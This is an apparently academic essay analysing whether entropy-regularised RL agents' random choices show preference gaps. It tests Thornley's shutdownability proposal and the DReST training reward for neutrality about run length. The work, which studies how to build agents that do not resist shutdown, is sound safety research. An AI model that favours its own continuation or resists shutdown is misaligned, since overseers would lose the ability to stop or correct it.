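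Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) defend independence with an example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads to one that gives a banana on heads, if both give chocolate on tails. This is convincing when only the prizes matter, but the entropy bonus depends on how the agent chooses and is not part of either prize. Economists have discussed similar human preferences, notably Mark Machina in his work on people who deliberately randomise.

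Longer tasks have the same structure if policies are mixed by averaging their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure lists the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Averaging two policies' action probabilities state by state is the wrong way to mix them, because it also changes how often the agent visits each state. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure and that the entropy term is concave in it. They work mainly with average rewards, but their argument extends to discounted ones. A policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of two others therefore scores at least the average of their scores. Mixing policies this way can produce a higher score than either policy has, but never a lower score than the worse one.

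Concavity also helps explain why the regret identity uses the visits of π rather than those of π*. The tangent to the curve of scores is flat at the maximum, so a policy's shortfall is the distance from that tangent down to the curve. Neu and colleagues calculate this distance for the entropy term as the KL divergence between the action probabilities of π and π*, weighted by the visits of π.

### The agent's own randomness and outside chance

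The objective rewards only the randomness that the agent sets through its policy. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip before each choice. A and B are again both worth 1, and α = 1. One agent takes A on heads and B on tails, so its policy is deterministic in both states and it scores 1. Another agent ignores the coin and picks A or B with probability 1/2 each, which scores 1.69. An observer who can't see the coin would record the same frequencies of A and B from both agents.

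The environment's randomness affects a soft Q-value only through E[V(s′)], the average soft value of the next state. Suppose an action leads to a state with soft value 2 with probability w, and otherwise to a state with soft value 0. With no immediate reward or discounting, its soft Q-value is 2w, which is linear in w and includes no bonus for uncertainty. For fixed soft values, the soft Q-values therefore rank lotteries over next states by expected utility, with V as the utility. They satisfy independence for the environment's randomness and are risk-neutral in units of soft value, although the score fails independence for the agent's own randomness.

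The risk-seeking formula, which replaces this average with α ln E[exp(V(s′)/α)], does not. With α = 1, it gives the earlier gamble a value of 1.57, above the sure reward of 1, although the gamble's soft Q-value is only 0.6. Liu adds that learning risk-seeking values can take exponentially many samples in 1/(α(1 − γ)), whereas learning a soft-optimal policy takes only a polynomial number.

### Policies with the same outcomes can rank differently

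Because the bonus depends on action probabilities, it depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. Suppose the agent has two buttons, A1 and A2, that do the same thing and are each worth 1. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, always pressing A1 scores 1, while choosing between A1 and A2 with equal probability scores 1.69. Both policies always produce the same outcome, so a ranking of outcomes alone could not separate them.

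The extra button also changes the best policy, which now produces A's outcome 84% of the time instead of 73%, though the outcomes themselves have not changed. A designer can restore the 73% with a KL penalty and a reference policy that gives probability 1/4 to each A button and 1/2 to B. The ranking still depends on which buttons a policy presses. Always pressing A1 scores −0.39 and splitting evenly between A1 and A2 scores 0.31, though both policies always produce A's outcome.

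Subramani and colleagues call a policy's distribution over trajectories its *trajectory lottery*, and they prove that two policies with the same trajectory lottery get the same penalised score. If trajectories record the agent's actions, such policies must choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they visit, so they receive the same rewards and penalties.

The objective ranks only the lotteries over trajectories that some policy can produce. In the gambling example, no policy wins more than 20% of the time, so the objective gives no score to a lottery in which the agent gambles and always wins.

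We could extend the score to such lotteries in more than one way. One extension adds the entropy of the agent's action to the expected reward. The sure win then scores 3, because the agent always gambles and its action has no entropy. Another extension also subtracts α times the KL divergence of the lottery's chances of winning and losing after a gamble from the real chances. This divergence is ln 5, so for α = 1 the sure win scores 3 − ln 5 = 1.39. Both extensions agree with J on every lottery that a policy can produce, and both give the soft-optimal policy 1.51, so they rank the sure win on opposite sides of that policy.

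The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as Bowling and colleagues state them, apply to every lottery over finite histories, including those that the environment rules out, so completeness in this sense requires more than a complete ranking of policies. Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on preference gaps between trajectories, so the ranking of policies alone does not show whether a soft-optimal agent has those gaps.

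### No fixed reward gives this ranking

A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step of the trajectory. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about putting the same step in front of two histories, and prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward produces it, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. Since the penalised objective violates the independence axiom, no Markov reward and discount can reproduce its ranking.

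Subramani and colleagues give a more direct argument that uses only lotteries policies can produce. In their example, the agent chooses once between two trajectories with equal total reward. Suppose some rule gives each trajectory a number and scores each policy by the average of these numbers over the trajectories it produces. If the two deterministic policies tie, the trajectories have the same number, so every mixture ties too. Their objective penalises entropy, so it ranks mixtures below both deterministic policies, but the same argument applies when the objective rewards entropy.

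This proof rules out much more than Markov rewards, because the rule can depend on the whole trajectory. The result holds even if an agent's reward depends on everything it has done so far, or on whether it eventually reaches some goal.

Including the penalty in the reward does not avoid the problem. If the agent receives r(s,a) − α ln(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) at each step, this reproduces J, but the reward changes whenever the policy changes. Using π* in the logarithm keeps the reward fixed but removes the differences between policies. With an entropy bonus, A worth 1, B worth 0 and α = 1, the fixed reward is 1 − ln 0.731 = 1.313 for A and 0 − ln 0.269 = 1.313 for B. Every policy then scores 1.313, including always taking B, so the soft-optimal policy is still optimal under this reward only because all policies tie.

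The penalised objective also can't express some rankings of policies. Subramani and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, A and B, where both actions always move the agent to the other state and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. In the ranking they want, policies that take different actions in the two states beat policies that take the same action in both. No reward with a penalty on each state's action probabilities can produce this ranking. The agent's choice never affects where it goes next, so switching from A to B in the second state changes the score by the same amount whatever the agent does in the first. To produce the ranking, that switch would have to raise the score if the agent takes A in the first state and lower it if the agent takes B there.

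### Why completeness alone proves little

Any function that gives each policy a real number ranks policies completely, even one that gives 1 to a favourite policy and 0 to all the others. Restricting ourselves to penalised objectives does not help much if we can choose the reward after seeing the behaviour. For any policy π with full support, let the reward for each action be α ln π(a|s). With an entropy bonus, the weights exp(r/α) are then the probabilities π(a|s), which sum to 1, so the soft value of every state is 0 and the soft-optimal policy is π itself. With α = 1, the rewards are −0.31 and −1.31 for the 73/27 policy, and both are −0.69 for an even split. The ice cream customer who picks at random between pistachio and mint because of a preference gap would, on that day's menu, fit such an objective as well as an agent trained with an entropy bonus. The fact that a random policy maximises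 some complete ranking is therefore no evidence against preference gaps. It becomes informative only if we have independent evidence of the reward and the penalty weight, such as the code that trained the agent, or if the same reward also predicts choices we did not use to construct it.

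## What preferences would an observer infer from a soft-optimal agent's choices?

To infer an agent's preferences from its choices, an observer has to decide what the options are and how consistently the agent must choose one of them to count as preferring it. For a soft-optimal agent, the inferred preferences depend almost entirely on these two decisions. Suppose an agent with α = 1 and an even reference policy chooses between pairs drawn from Y (worth 0), X (worth 3) and Y+ (worth 6). Y+ is an improved version of Y, and X is something different. One observer could conclude that the agent ranks all the options, and another that it has no preferences. A third could find a preference gap between X and the two versions of Y.

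### Policies as the options

When the agent chooses between X and Y, its best policy, π*, takes X 95.3% of the time. If the options are policies, the agent always chooses π*. Thornley's definition equates preference with deterministic choice, so under it the agent strictly prefers π* to every other policy. Each draw of X or Y is then only a step in carrying out π*.

An observer who sees only the agent's sampled actions can estimate π*, the policy the agent ranks highest, but many different rankings put π* first. To learn how the agent ranks the other policies, the observer would have to make π* unavailable and have the agent commit to one of those that remain.

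Even then, the agent may choose at random. The earlier example offered a choice between A, worth 1, and B, worth 0, with an entropy bonus. An agent that must commit to either "always A" or a fair coin picks the coin, which scores higher. If it can instead randomise between these two policies, and the bonus depends on the overall probabilities of A and B, it follows "always A" 46% of the time and the coin 54% of the time, because this gives A its ideal probability of 73%.

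A similar question arises about people. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) describes a consistent finding that people often choose differently when they face the same options many times. They do so even when they get no feedback to learn from, and when only one choice is paid, so varying their answers does not build a portfolio. If some people prefer the mixture itself, a single answer reveals little about that preference.

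### Actions as the options, with deterministic choice

When the options are X, Y and Y+ themselves, the soft-optimal policy gives each one a positive probability, so the agent never chooses any of them deterministically. By Thornley's definition, it has no preference between any two of them, including Y+ and Y, even though it chooses Y+ 99.75% of the time.

The sweetening test can't find a preference gap in this agent. The agent doesn't prefer any option to another, so no option has a sweetening or a souring. The condition for indifference, that every sweetening or souring creates a preference, is then trivially true, so the agent counts as indifferent between all options. Its ordering is complete but no longer contains any information about the values 0, 3 and 6.

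Thornley and colleagues avoid this problem in their training. They want the probability of some actions to fall to zero, so they reject learning action values and applying a softmax to them. The learned values would settle a finite distance apart, so every action would keep some non-negligible probability.

Even their method doesn't produce probabilities of exactly zero in practice. They train with an exploration rate that falls to 0.001 but not to 0, and describe the resulting agents as pressing a button with probability "near-1" or choosing one trajectory "consistently" over another. To attribute any preferences to these agents, an observer has to treat a probability close to 1 as 1, which is reasonable but requires a threshold.

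### A threshold for reliable choice

Suppose the observer counts a choice as a preference if the agent makes it at least 99% of the time. By the odds formula, an agent with an even reference then prefers one option to another when its value is higher by at least

α ln 99 ≈ 4.6α.

The agent prefers Y+ to Y, because their values differ by 6. It has no preference between X and Y, or between X and Y+, because their values differ by only 3. The ice cream customer shows the same pattern, which Thornley uses to diagnose incomplete preferences, but this agent's choices all come from a complete scale of values.

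The apparent gap depends on the threshold, as the table shows.

| Pair | Probability of the better option | 95% threshold | 99% threshold | 99.9% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y+ and Y | 99.75% | Y+ preferred | Y+ preferred | No preference |
| Y+ and X | 95.3% | Y+ preferred | No preference | No preference |
| X and Y | 95.3% | X preferred | No preference | No preference |

With a threshold of 95%, the agent has a complete ranking without ties, and with a threshold of 99.9%, it prefers no option to any other. Only thresholds between about 95.3% and 99.75% produce the gap.

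If the value of Y+ is raised to 8, the agent takes Y+ over X 99.3% of the time, which counts as a preference under the 99% threshold. Any value of at least 7.6 would be enough. In Thornley's terms, the agent is at most *locally incomplete*, meaning that a large enough improvement or worsening produces a preference. He wants shutdownable agents to be *globally incomplete* about trajectories of different lengths, so that no improvement or worsening, however large, produces one. A soft-optimal agent with an even reference can't look globally incomplete under a 99% threshold, because if it has no preference between two options, improving either of them by 9.2α always creates one.

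The threshold can also make a difference in value look like a gap. An improvement to Y counts as a sweetening only if it is worth at least 4.6. For the agent to prefer the improved Y to X, the improvement must be worth at least 7.6, because X is worth 3 more than Y. Any improvement in between looks like evidence of a gap. The width of this range equals the difference in value between X and Y, so the larger the difference hidden by the threshold, the wider the apparent gap. If X and Y were worth the same, the range would vanish and the agent would appear indifferent. Only improvements to Y have this effect, because the agent prefers any sweetened version of X to Y.

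No threshold is obviously correct. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) avoids choosing one by using a method Peter Fishburn introduced in 1978. For each number λ between 0 and 1, the observer keeps every option whose probability is at least λ times that of the most probable option on the menu. If X, Y and Y+ are available, λ = 1 keeps only Y+, λ = 0.01 keeps Y+ and X, and λ = 0.001 keeps all three.

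Ok and Tserenjigmid compare patterns of random choice by the values of λ at which the kept options are the best ones under some preference relation, which may be incomplete. They find that the Luce model, in which each option has a fixed positive weight and the agent chooses in proportion to the weights, is as rational by this measure as any pattern can be. With an even reference, a soft-optimal agent facing a single decision follows this model with weights exp(q/α), so its choices are consistent with some preference relation at every λ. That relation is complete at some values of λ and incomplete at others, even though the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

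The lowest useful threshold for pairs is 50%. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a study of how to learn people's preferences from their choices, assumes only that choices reflect preferences more often than not. That assumption is enough to recover the ranking Y+, X, Y from this agent's choices. The assumption fails when a skewed reference policy makes the agent choose the worse option more often, as in the earlier example with a reference of (0.1, 0.9).

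### Semiorders

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that utility theory usually treats indifference as transitive, which requires people to distinguish utilities perfectly. He allowed for a *just noticeable difference*, below which a person can't tell two utilities apart. The resulting relation, a *semiorder*, ranks two options only if their utilities are far enough apart. As in the pattern of X, Y and Y+, a person can then be indifferent between Y and X and between X and Y+, yet prefer Y+ to Y.

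So the same three choices can indicate either intransitive indifference or a preference gap. Thornley and colleagues classify them as a gap because they explicitly assume that indifference is transitive, as is standard in decision theory. But the choices show incompleteness only if the observer has already ruled out a just noticeable difference, and a 99% threshold creates one.

R. Duncan Luce connected semiorders to random choice. His 1959 book proposed that people choose options in proportion to fixed weights, and used probability thresholds to turn such choices into preferences. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, reports that Fred Roberts later studied when these thresholds produce a family of semiorders. Horan's own model, developed further in *Stochastic semi-orders* (2021), combines Luce's semiorders with his 1959 choice model. The person first discards every option that is clearly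 worse than another, then chooses among the rest in proportion to their weights. Clearly inferior options therefore have zero probability, whereas Horan objects that Luce's 1959 model gives even terrible options some chance of being chosen. The soft-optimal policy also gives every option some chance, so it corresponds to the special case of Horan's model in which the person discards nothing.

Semiorders also allow a better test than three options can. Horan gives two conditions that every semiorder satisfies. One is that if a is preferred to b, and c to d, then a is preferred to d or c is preferred to b. A threshold on values guarantees this. If a is at least 4.6α above b, and c is at least 4.6α above d, then the differences a − d and c − b add up to at least 9.2α, so at least one of them must be at least 4.6α.

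The preferences Thornley wants agents to have violate this condition. Let a and b be short trajectories and c and d long ones. His agents may prefer a to b and c to d, but they have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. A soft-optimal agent's pairwise choices can't show that pattern at any threshold, provided each trajectory keeps a fixed weight in the reference policy. For example, if the better trajectory of each length is worth 6 and the worse one 0, the agent takes the better short trajectory over the worse long one 99.75% of the time. Two ranked pairs with no preference across them are therefore stronger evidence of a gap than Thornley's three options.

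### Log-odds and value differences

Thresholds discard most of the information in the choice probabilities. The agent chooses Y over X 4.7% of the time and Y+ over X 95.3% of the time. At the 99% threshold, an observer would infer no preference in either case, even though improving Y to Y+ reverses the agent's usual choice.

The *log-odds* between two options, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, keep this information. With an even reference,

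α ln(p(X)/p(Y)) = q(X) − q(Y).

In the example, the log-odds are 3 for X over Y, 3 for Y+ over X and 6 for Y+ over Y, which equal the differences in value. An observer who knows α can recover all the values up to an additive constant. Without α, the observer learns their order and the ratios of their differences.

If the reference is uneven, the observer first subtracts the reference's log-odds from the log-odds of the agent's choices. The agent with a reference of (0.1, 0.9) takes the better action with probability 0.232, which gives log-odds of −1.20. Subtracting the reference's log-odds of −2.20 leaves 1.00, which is the true difference in value when α = 1.

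Economists have also used choice probabilities to measure how strong a preference is. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) considers a person who has only noisy evidence about the value of each option. The strength of the person's preferences affects the choice probabilities, so an analyst can recover it from them. A person who knew the values exactly would choose deterministically and reveal only how the options rank. A soft-optimal agent can know its values exactly and still reveal the differences between them, because the penalty makes its choice probabilities depend on those differences.

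An observer could tell a soft-optimal agent from one with a preference gap by improving Y and measuring how the agent's log-odds of choosing Y over X change. If the reference odds stay the same, improving Y by an amount d raises the soft-optimal agent's log-odds by d/α, whether it had been choosing Y half the time or once in a thousand choices. Plotted against d, the log-odds form a straight line with slope 1/α. If a preference gap makes the agent ignore the improvement when it compares Y with X, the line is flat.

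The observer can also compare this rise with the log-odds in a direct choice between Y+ and Y. For a soft-optimal agent, the two must be equal. In the example, improving Y to Y+ raises the log-odds against X by 6, from −3 to 3, and the log-odds of Y+ over Y are also 6. The observer can make this comparison without knowing α or the value of the improvement.

The ice cream customer would fail this test. Suppose the customer chooses mint over pistachio half the time, whether or not the mint has chips, and chooses mint with chips over plain mint in all of 1,000 choices. At 95% confidence, the chance of choosing plain mint over mint with chips is then below about 0.3%, so the direct log-odds between them are at least 5.8 in favor of chips. A soft-optimal agent with an even reference that split evenly between plain mint and pistachio would choose mint with chips over pistachio at least 99.7% of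 the time, but the customer does so only half the time.

Real results may fall between these extremes. Thornley's definition of a gap requires only that the agent choose at random both before and after the improvement, so the probabilities can change. If a customer takes mint over another flavor 50% of the time, and mint with chips over that same flavor 60% of the time, the customer still has a gap on this definition, though the log-odds have risen by 0.4. The slope therefore measures how much an improvement matters in a particular comparison, while the definition depends only on whether the choice becomes deterministic.

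### What the slope test needs

The observer needs enough choices to estimate the log-odds. With n choices and a probability p, the standard error of that estimate is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). If the agent chooses roughly evenly, detecting an improvement worth 0.1α at two standard errors takes about 3,200 choices before the improvement and as many after it. Estimation is much harder when the agent rarely chooses one of the options. An agent that picks the less likely option once in 22,000 choices will probably never pick it in 1,000, and the observer can then only put a lower bound on the log-odds in favor of the other option. An observer who can read the probabilities directly from the agent's policy doesn't need to estimate them from choices.

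Intermediate options can also help an observer measure a large difference in value. With α = 1 and an even reference, an agent choosing between options worth 0 and 20 takes the worse one about once in 485 million choices. If the observer adds options worth 4, 8, 12 and 16 and tests only neighbouring pairs, the agent takes the worse option in each pair about once in 56 choices. Adding the five log-odds gives the full difference of 20. Horan multiplies the odds along the same kind of chain to identify the relative weights of options that a person never confuses with each other.

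The observer also has to know the reference policy, or at least know that the improvement doesn't change the reference's odds. Suppose the reference is equally likely to take X or Y, but nine times as likely to take X as Y+. With α = 1, an improvement worth 2.2 would leave the agent's odds unchanged, because the reference cancels it. The line would look flat, and an observer who didn't correct for the reference could mistake a soft-optimal agent for one with a preference gap.

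To predict the slope, the observer must know how much the improvement is worth to the agent. In a task with several steps, this is the change in the soft Q-value, which may be smaller than the change in reward. Suppose an action leads to a later choice between rewards of 1 and 0, with a uniform reference and α = 1. Raising the larger reward from 1 to 2 raises the action's soft Q-value by only 0.81, because the agent will sometimes choose the reward of 0. Raising both rewards by 1 raises the soft Q-value by 1.

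Finally, a slope below 1/α is evidence against the soft-optimal formula, but not necessarily evidence of a preference gap. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, notes that some comparisons are harder than others for reasons besides the difference in utility. It cites a model by He and Natenzon in which choice probabilities depend on that difference and, separately, on how hard the options are to compare. Mint with chips is easier to compare with plain mint than with pistachio, so a customer with a complete ranking might respond strongly to the chips when the alternative is plain mint and weakly when it is pistachio. A slope of exactly 1/α also doesn't prove that the agent has an entropy bonus, since some kinds of random noise in its values would produce the same line.

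## Can the optimum of a complete ranking still have preference gaps?

A soft-optimal policy maximises a complete ranking of policies, but this doesn't rule out its randomness reflecting preference gaps. The policy at the top of a complete ranking may treat some pairs of outcomes just as an agent with a preference gap would. Thornley and colleagues have trained agents on an objective of this kind. A more abstract reason is that an entropy bonus is mathematically the same as caution towards a set of possible rewards, and economists use such sets to represent incomplete preferences.

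### A reward for varying the length of a run

Thornley and colleagues want agents that choose at random between trajectories of different lengths but reliably take the best trajectory of any given length. They train these agents in *gridworlds*, small maps that an agent crosses one square at a time, collecting coins. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent reaches a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one.

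An ordinary reward teaches the agent to press the button almost every time. The alternative is DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. It groups runs, called mini-episodes, into a series called a meta-episode, and it pays less for a length that the agent has already chosen often in that series. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

Here N counts the earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor m is the largest total coin value a run of this length can collect, so the best run of each length earns 1 before the multiplier applies. An agent that chose every length equally often would have chosen each one (i−1)/k times. The multiplier is above 1 for lengths chosen less often than this and below 1 for lengths chosen more often. With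 λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent whose first two runs were long gets a multiplier of 0.9 for a third long run and 1.11 for a short one.

An agent that remembered earlier mini-episodes could vary the lengths on a fixed schedule. But these agents observe only their position, the remaining coins and whether the button is still there. Every mini-episode looks the same to them, so they must use the same probabilities each time.

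Suppose a meta-episode has two mini-episodes, and the agent always collects the best coin and makes a long run with probability p. The first run earns 1. The second earns 0.949 if the agent repeats the length and 1.054 if it changes, and it changes with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected total is

1.949 + 0.211 p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1/2. The last term works like an entropy bonus, since it is zero for a deterministic choice and largest for an even split. Yet the objective is ordinary expected reward over the pair of runs. The curve appears because the agent has to use one policy twice without knowing what it did the first time.

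### Which split is optimal?

Thornley and colleagues score agents on two measures. USEFULNESS is the expected share of the coin value available on a run of the chosen length that the agent collects. NEUTRALITY is their entropy score applied to the run's length, so with two lengths its maximum is 1. They state a theorem that, in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximises expected return is maximally USEFUL and maximally NEUTRAL.

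The claim about USEFULNESS holds, because the multiplier is always positive and collecting more on a run of a given length always pays. The claim about NEUTRALITY holds for short meta-episodes but not for all of them. With two lengths and the best coin collected every time, the expected reward in mini-episode i is

λ^(−(i−1)/2) × [p(1 − (1−λ)p)^(i−1) + (1−p)(1 − (1−λ)(1−p))^(i−1)].

With λ = 0.9, an even split earns the highest total over 50 mini-episodes. Over 64 mini-episodes, the number used in the main experiment, an even split earns 66.9 and a 68/32 split earns 67.6.

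The uneven split does better because the run length chosen less often gets a much larger reward multiplier. After 57 long runs and 6 short ones, the multiplier is 14.7 for a short run and 0.07 for a long one. An agent that makes a short run one time in ten then has an expected reward of 1.53 in the last mini-episode, compared with about 1 after a balanced history. Evening out the choice in one mini-episode can lower the rewards in later ones, contrary to an assumption in the published proof.

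The optimum is still random, which is enough for the argument about gaps. The trained agents ended up closer to an even split than this optimum is, possibly because of how they learn. If the algorithm credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode, learning stops where both lengths give the same reward, which is at the even split.

### What the agents learned

The main experiment trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents whose reward for each coin was its value. Each agent played 2,048 meta-episodes of 64 mini-episodes, or 131,072 mini-episodes in total. The agents learned with a simple version of REINFORCE, which makes actions more probable when high rewards follow them.

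| Reward | NEUTRALITY | Equivalent split between lengths | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReST | 0.9945 | 54/46 | 0.900 |
| Default | 0.199 | 97/3 | 0.936 |

The DReST agents chose the run length almost evenly and then usually took the best coin available at that length. They lost little USEFULNESS, although this measure doesn't count the value an agent gives up by choosing a short run. An agent that makes a short run and takes the coin worth 2 gets the maximum score, even though a long run would have reached the coin worth 3. In eight other gridworlds, the DReST agents were again close to maximally NEUTRAL and about as USEFUL as the default agents.

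Dividing by m requires the designer to know the most that a run of each length can collect, which may be impossible outside a gridworld. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran a "lopsided" test without the division. One length led to a coin worth 1 and the other to a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. The researchers suggest lowering λ for larger imbalances.

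### The argument that these agents have gaps

Thornley and colleagues infer preference gaps from three choices that DReST agents make in two gridworlds. In one, the agents consistently choose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but they choose at random between the long run with the better coin and a short run with a coin worth 1. In the other, which has only one coin, they choose at random between a long run and a short run that both collect it. The better coin sweetens the long run but doesn't make the agents reliably choose the long run over the short one. This pattern is a preference gap on the behavioural definition if indifference is transitive.

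The experiment used separate agents for each gridworld, so no single agent made all three choices. Three people who each rank flavours completely could together produce the ice cream customer's pattern, so combining different agents' choices doesn't show that any one of them has a preference gap. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a single agent trained in several gridworlds to show the same pattern. Biyani and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Carissa Cullen and others on generalising stochastic choice in reinforcement learning agents and language models.

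The expectation is reasonable, because the reward formula produces the pattern. Without the delay discount or the multiplier, a long run that collects the coin worth 1 earns 1/2 in the gridworld where a long run could have collected 2, and 1 in the gridworld with one coin. The best run of each length always earns 1, whatever its coin is worth, so improving the best long run gives the agent no reason to choose long runs more often. The log-odds between the lengths don't change, as they wouldn't for the ice cream customer.

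Suppose one agent acts in both gridworlds and can tell them apart. Each policy has an average return over the two, which gives a complete ranking of policies. With short meta-episodes, the best policy makes all three choices as Thornley and colleagues describe. A complete ranking of policies can therefore have an optimum with preference gaps between trajectories.

A defender of the original claim could reply that the agent's real preferences are over policies and are complete. But then the claim no longer concerns the gaps Thornley wants, which are between trajectories. Thornley himself combines these gaps with completeness at another level. He expects his agents to have complete preferences once deployed, when every available action leads to a lottery over the same possible trajectory lengths.

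### Why not apply a softmax to action values?

A softmax over learned action values would also choose randomly. Thornley and colleagues reject it because it never stops choosing the inferior runs of each length, not because it ranks the options completely.

Suppose the agent chooses once among a long run worth 2, a long run worth 1 and a short run worth 1. With α = 1, a softmax picks the worse long run 21% of the time. With α = 0.1, it hardly ever picks that run, but the same is true of the short run.

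Dividing by m removes much of the difficulty. The values become 1, 1/2 and 1, so with α = 0.05 the agent takes the worse long run about once in 44,000 choices and splits the rest evenly between the other two. But with α this low, overestimating one of the tied values by only 0.05 turns the even split into 73/27. By contrast, DReST agents tolerated a tenfold difference in coin value.

Another solution is to give the agent a bonus only for the entropy of the run's length. With α = 1 and the original values of 2, 1 and 1, the best policy chooses the better long run 73% of the time and the short run 27% of the time. It never chooses the worse long run, because moving probability from it to the better long run adds coins without changing the entropy of the length. If the better long run is unavailable, the agent chooses each of the other two half the time. Thornley and colleagues plan to test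 a similar objective, a weighted sum of USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY.

This agent shows the full pattern of a preference gap. It chooses at random between long and short runs both before and after the improvement, but always takes the better long run over the worse one. Yet its objective is a single penalised score that ranks all policies. When the coin improves by 1, the log-odds in favour of the long run rise from 0 to 1, as they would for a soft-optimal agent with an ordinary entropy bonus. The agent therefore has a gap under the behavioural definition, even though it responds to every improvement under the slope test.

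### The entropy bonus as a worst case

The one-decision identity shows that, for any list of numbers u, one for each action,

Σ p(a)u(a) + αH(p) ≤ α ln Σ exp(u(a)/α),

with equality when p is the Boltzmann distribution for u. Moving the first sum to the right gives an upper limit on the entropy bonus for every u. The limit is exact when u(a) = α ln p(a), so if p has full support,

αH(p) = min over u of [α ln Σ exp(u(a)/α) − Σ p(a)u(a)].

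A policy that never takes some action approaches the minimum without reaching it.

Adding the expected reward Σ p(a)q(a) to both sides turns the penalised objective into a minimum of ordinary expected rewards. Each u defines an altered reward

r′(a) = q(a) − u(a) + α ln Σ exp(u/α),

and the policy's score is its expected reward under the least favourable of these. With a KL penalty, the altered rewards to consider are those that satisfy

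Σ π0(a) exp((q(a) − r′(a))/α) ≤ 1.

This limits how far rewards can fall, and if the reward for one action falls further, the rewards for others must fall less or rise. The least favourable reward for a policy p is q(a) − α ln(p(a)/π0(a)). It is lower than the original reward q(a) for actions that p takes more often than the reference policy π0 does, and higher for actions that p takes less often.

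The table shows the result for A worth 1 and B worth 0, with an even reference and α = 1.

| Policy | Worst-case reward for A | Worst-case reward for B | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Soft-optimal (73/27) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90/10 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 0.53 |

At the optimum, the two actions are equally good under the worst-case rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe this as a game against an imagined opponent who alters the rewards. They prove that, when the agent plays the optimal policy, the opponent lowers each action's reward by its advantage, the amount by which its soft Q-value exceeds the soft value of the state. The advantages in the table are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, so the opponent lowers A's reward by 0.38 and raises B's by 0.62.

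Several groups have proved versions of this result for tasks with many steps. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that the entropy objective equals the worst expected return over a set of rewards. The set depends on the policy because it limits the average change in reward over the states that the policy visits. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) covers any convex penalty. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) instead starts with a set of possible rewards and derives the penalty that corresponds to guarding against the worst of them. A later version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), uses a penalty on both policies and values.

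Eysenbach and Levine conclude that an agent with an entropy bonus is not robust to the reward it trained on, while Brekelmans and colleagues conclude that it is. Much of the disagreement comes from the constant α ln n, the difference between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform reference. A KL penalty lowers the score, so the score can be a guaranteed minimum for the original reward, but an entropy bonus rules this out by raising the score above the expected original reward.

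### Does the worst case reveal incomplete preferences?

Economists often represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that this works for preferences over lotteries that satisfy the independence and continuity axioms but may be incomplete. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if every utility function in some set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If two functions in the set rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders, neither lottery is at least as good as the other, and the preference has a gap.

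An agent with such gaps still has to choose, and it can do so cautiously. Itzhak Gilboa and three co-authors studied this kind of choice in 2010 for an agent with several probability distributions over the state of the world. The agent firmly judges one option at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. It extends these judgements to a complete ranking by valuing each option at its lowest expected utility across the distributions. The cautious expected utility model, published in 2015 by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva, applies similar caution to an agent with several utility functions. For each function, the agent finds the sure amount of money that is as good as a given lottery, and it values the lottery at the smallest of these amounts.

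The penalised objective also takes a minimum over a set, so we can read it as the cautious completion of an incomplete ranking. In the table, the altered reward (1, 0) favours A, and the altered reward (0.41, 1.61) favours B. Some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable, because if every altered reward ranked A at least as high as B, moving probability from B to A could never lower the score, and the 73/27 policy could not be the only optimal one.

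The incomplete ranking behind an ordinary soft-optimal policy is nearly empty. The altered reward of any one action can be raised by any amount and still satisfy the condition that defines the set. So for any two policies with different action probabilities, the first ranks higher under some altered rewards and the second under others. No preference holds under all of them, not even for an action worth a million over an action worth 0.

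With an entropy bonus for length alone, the same derivation gives a set of altered rewards, each of which adds one amount to every long run and another to every short run. Every altered reward ranks the long run with the better coin above the long run with the worse coin, because both receive the same addition. The altered rewards differ in how they rank long runs against short ones, because the additions can favour either length by any amount. The unanimous ranking therefore contains preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which is what Thornley wants. In this example, a complete penalised ranking is a cautious completion of the incomplete preferences he describes.

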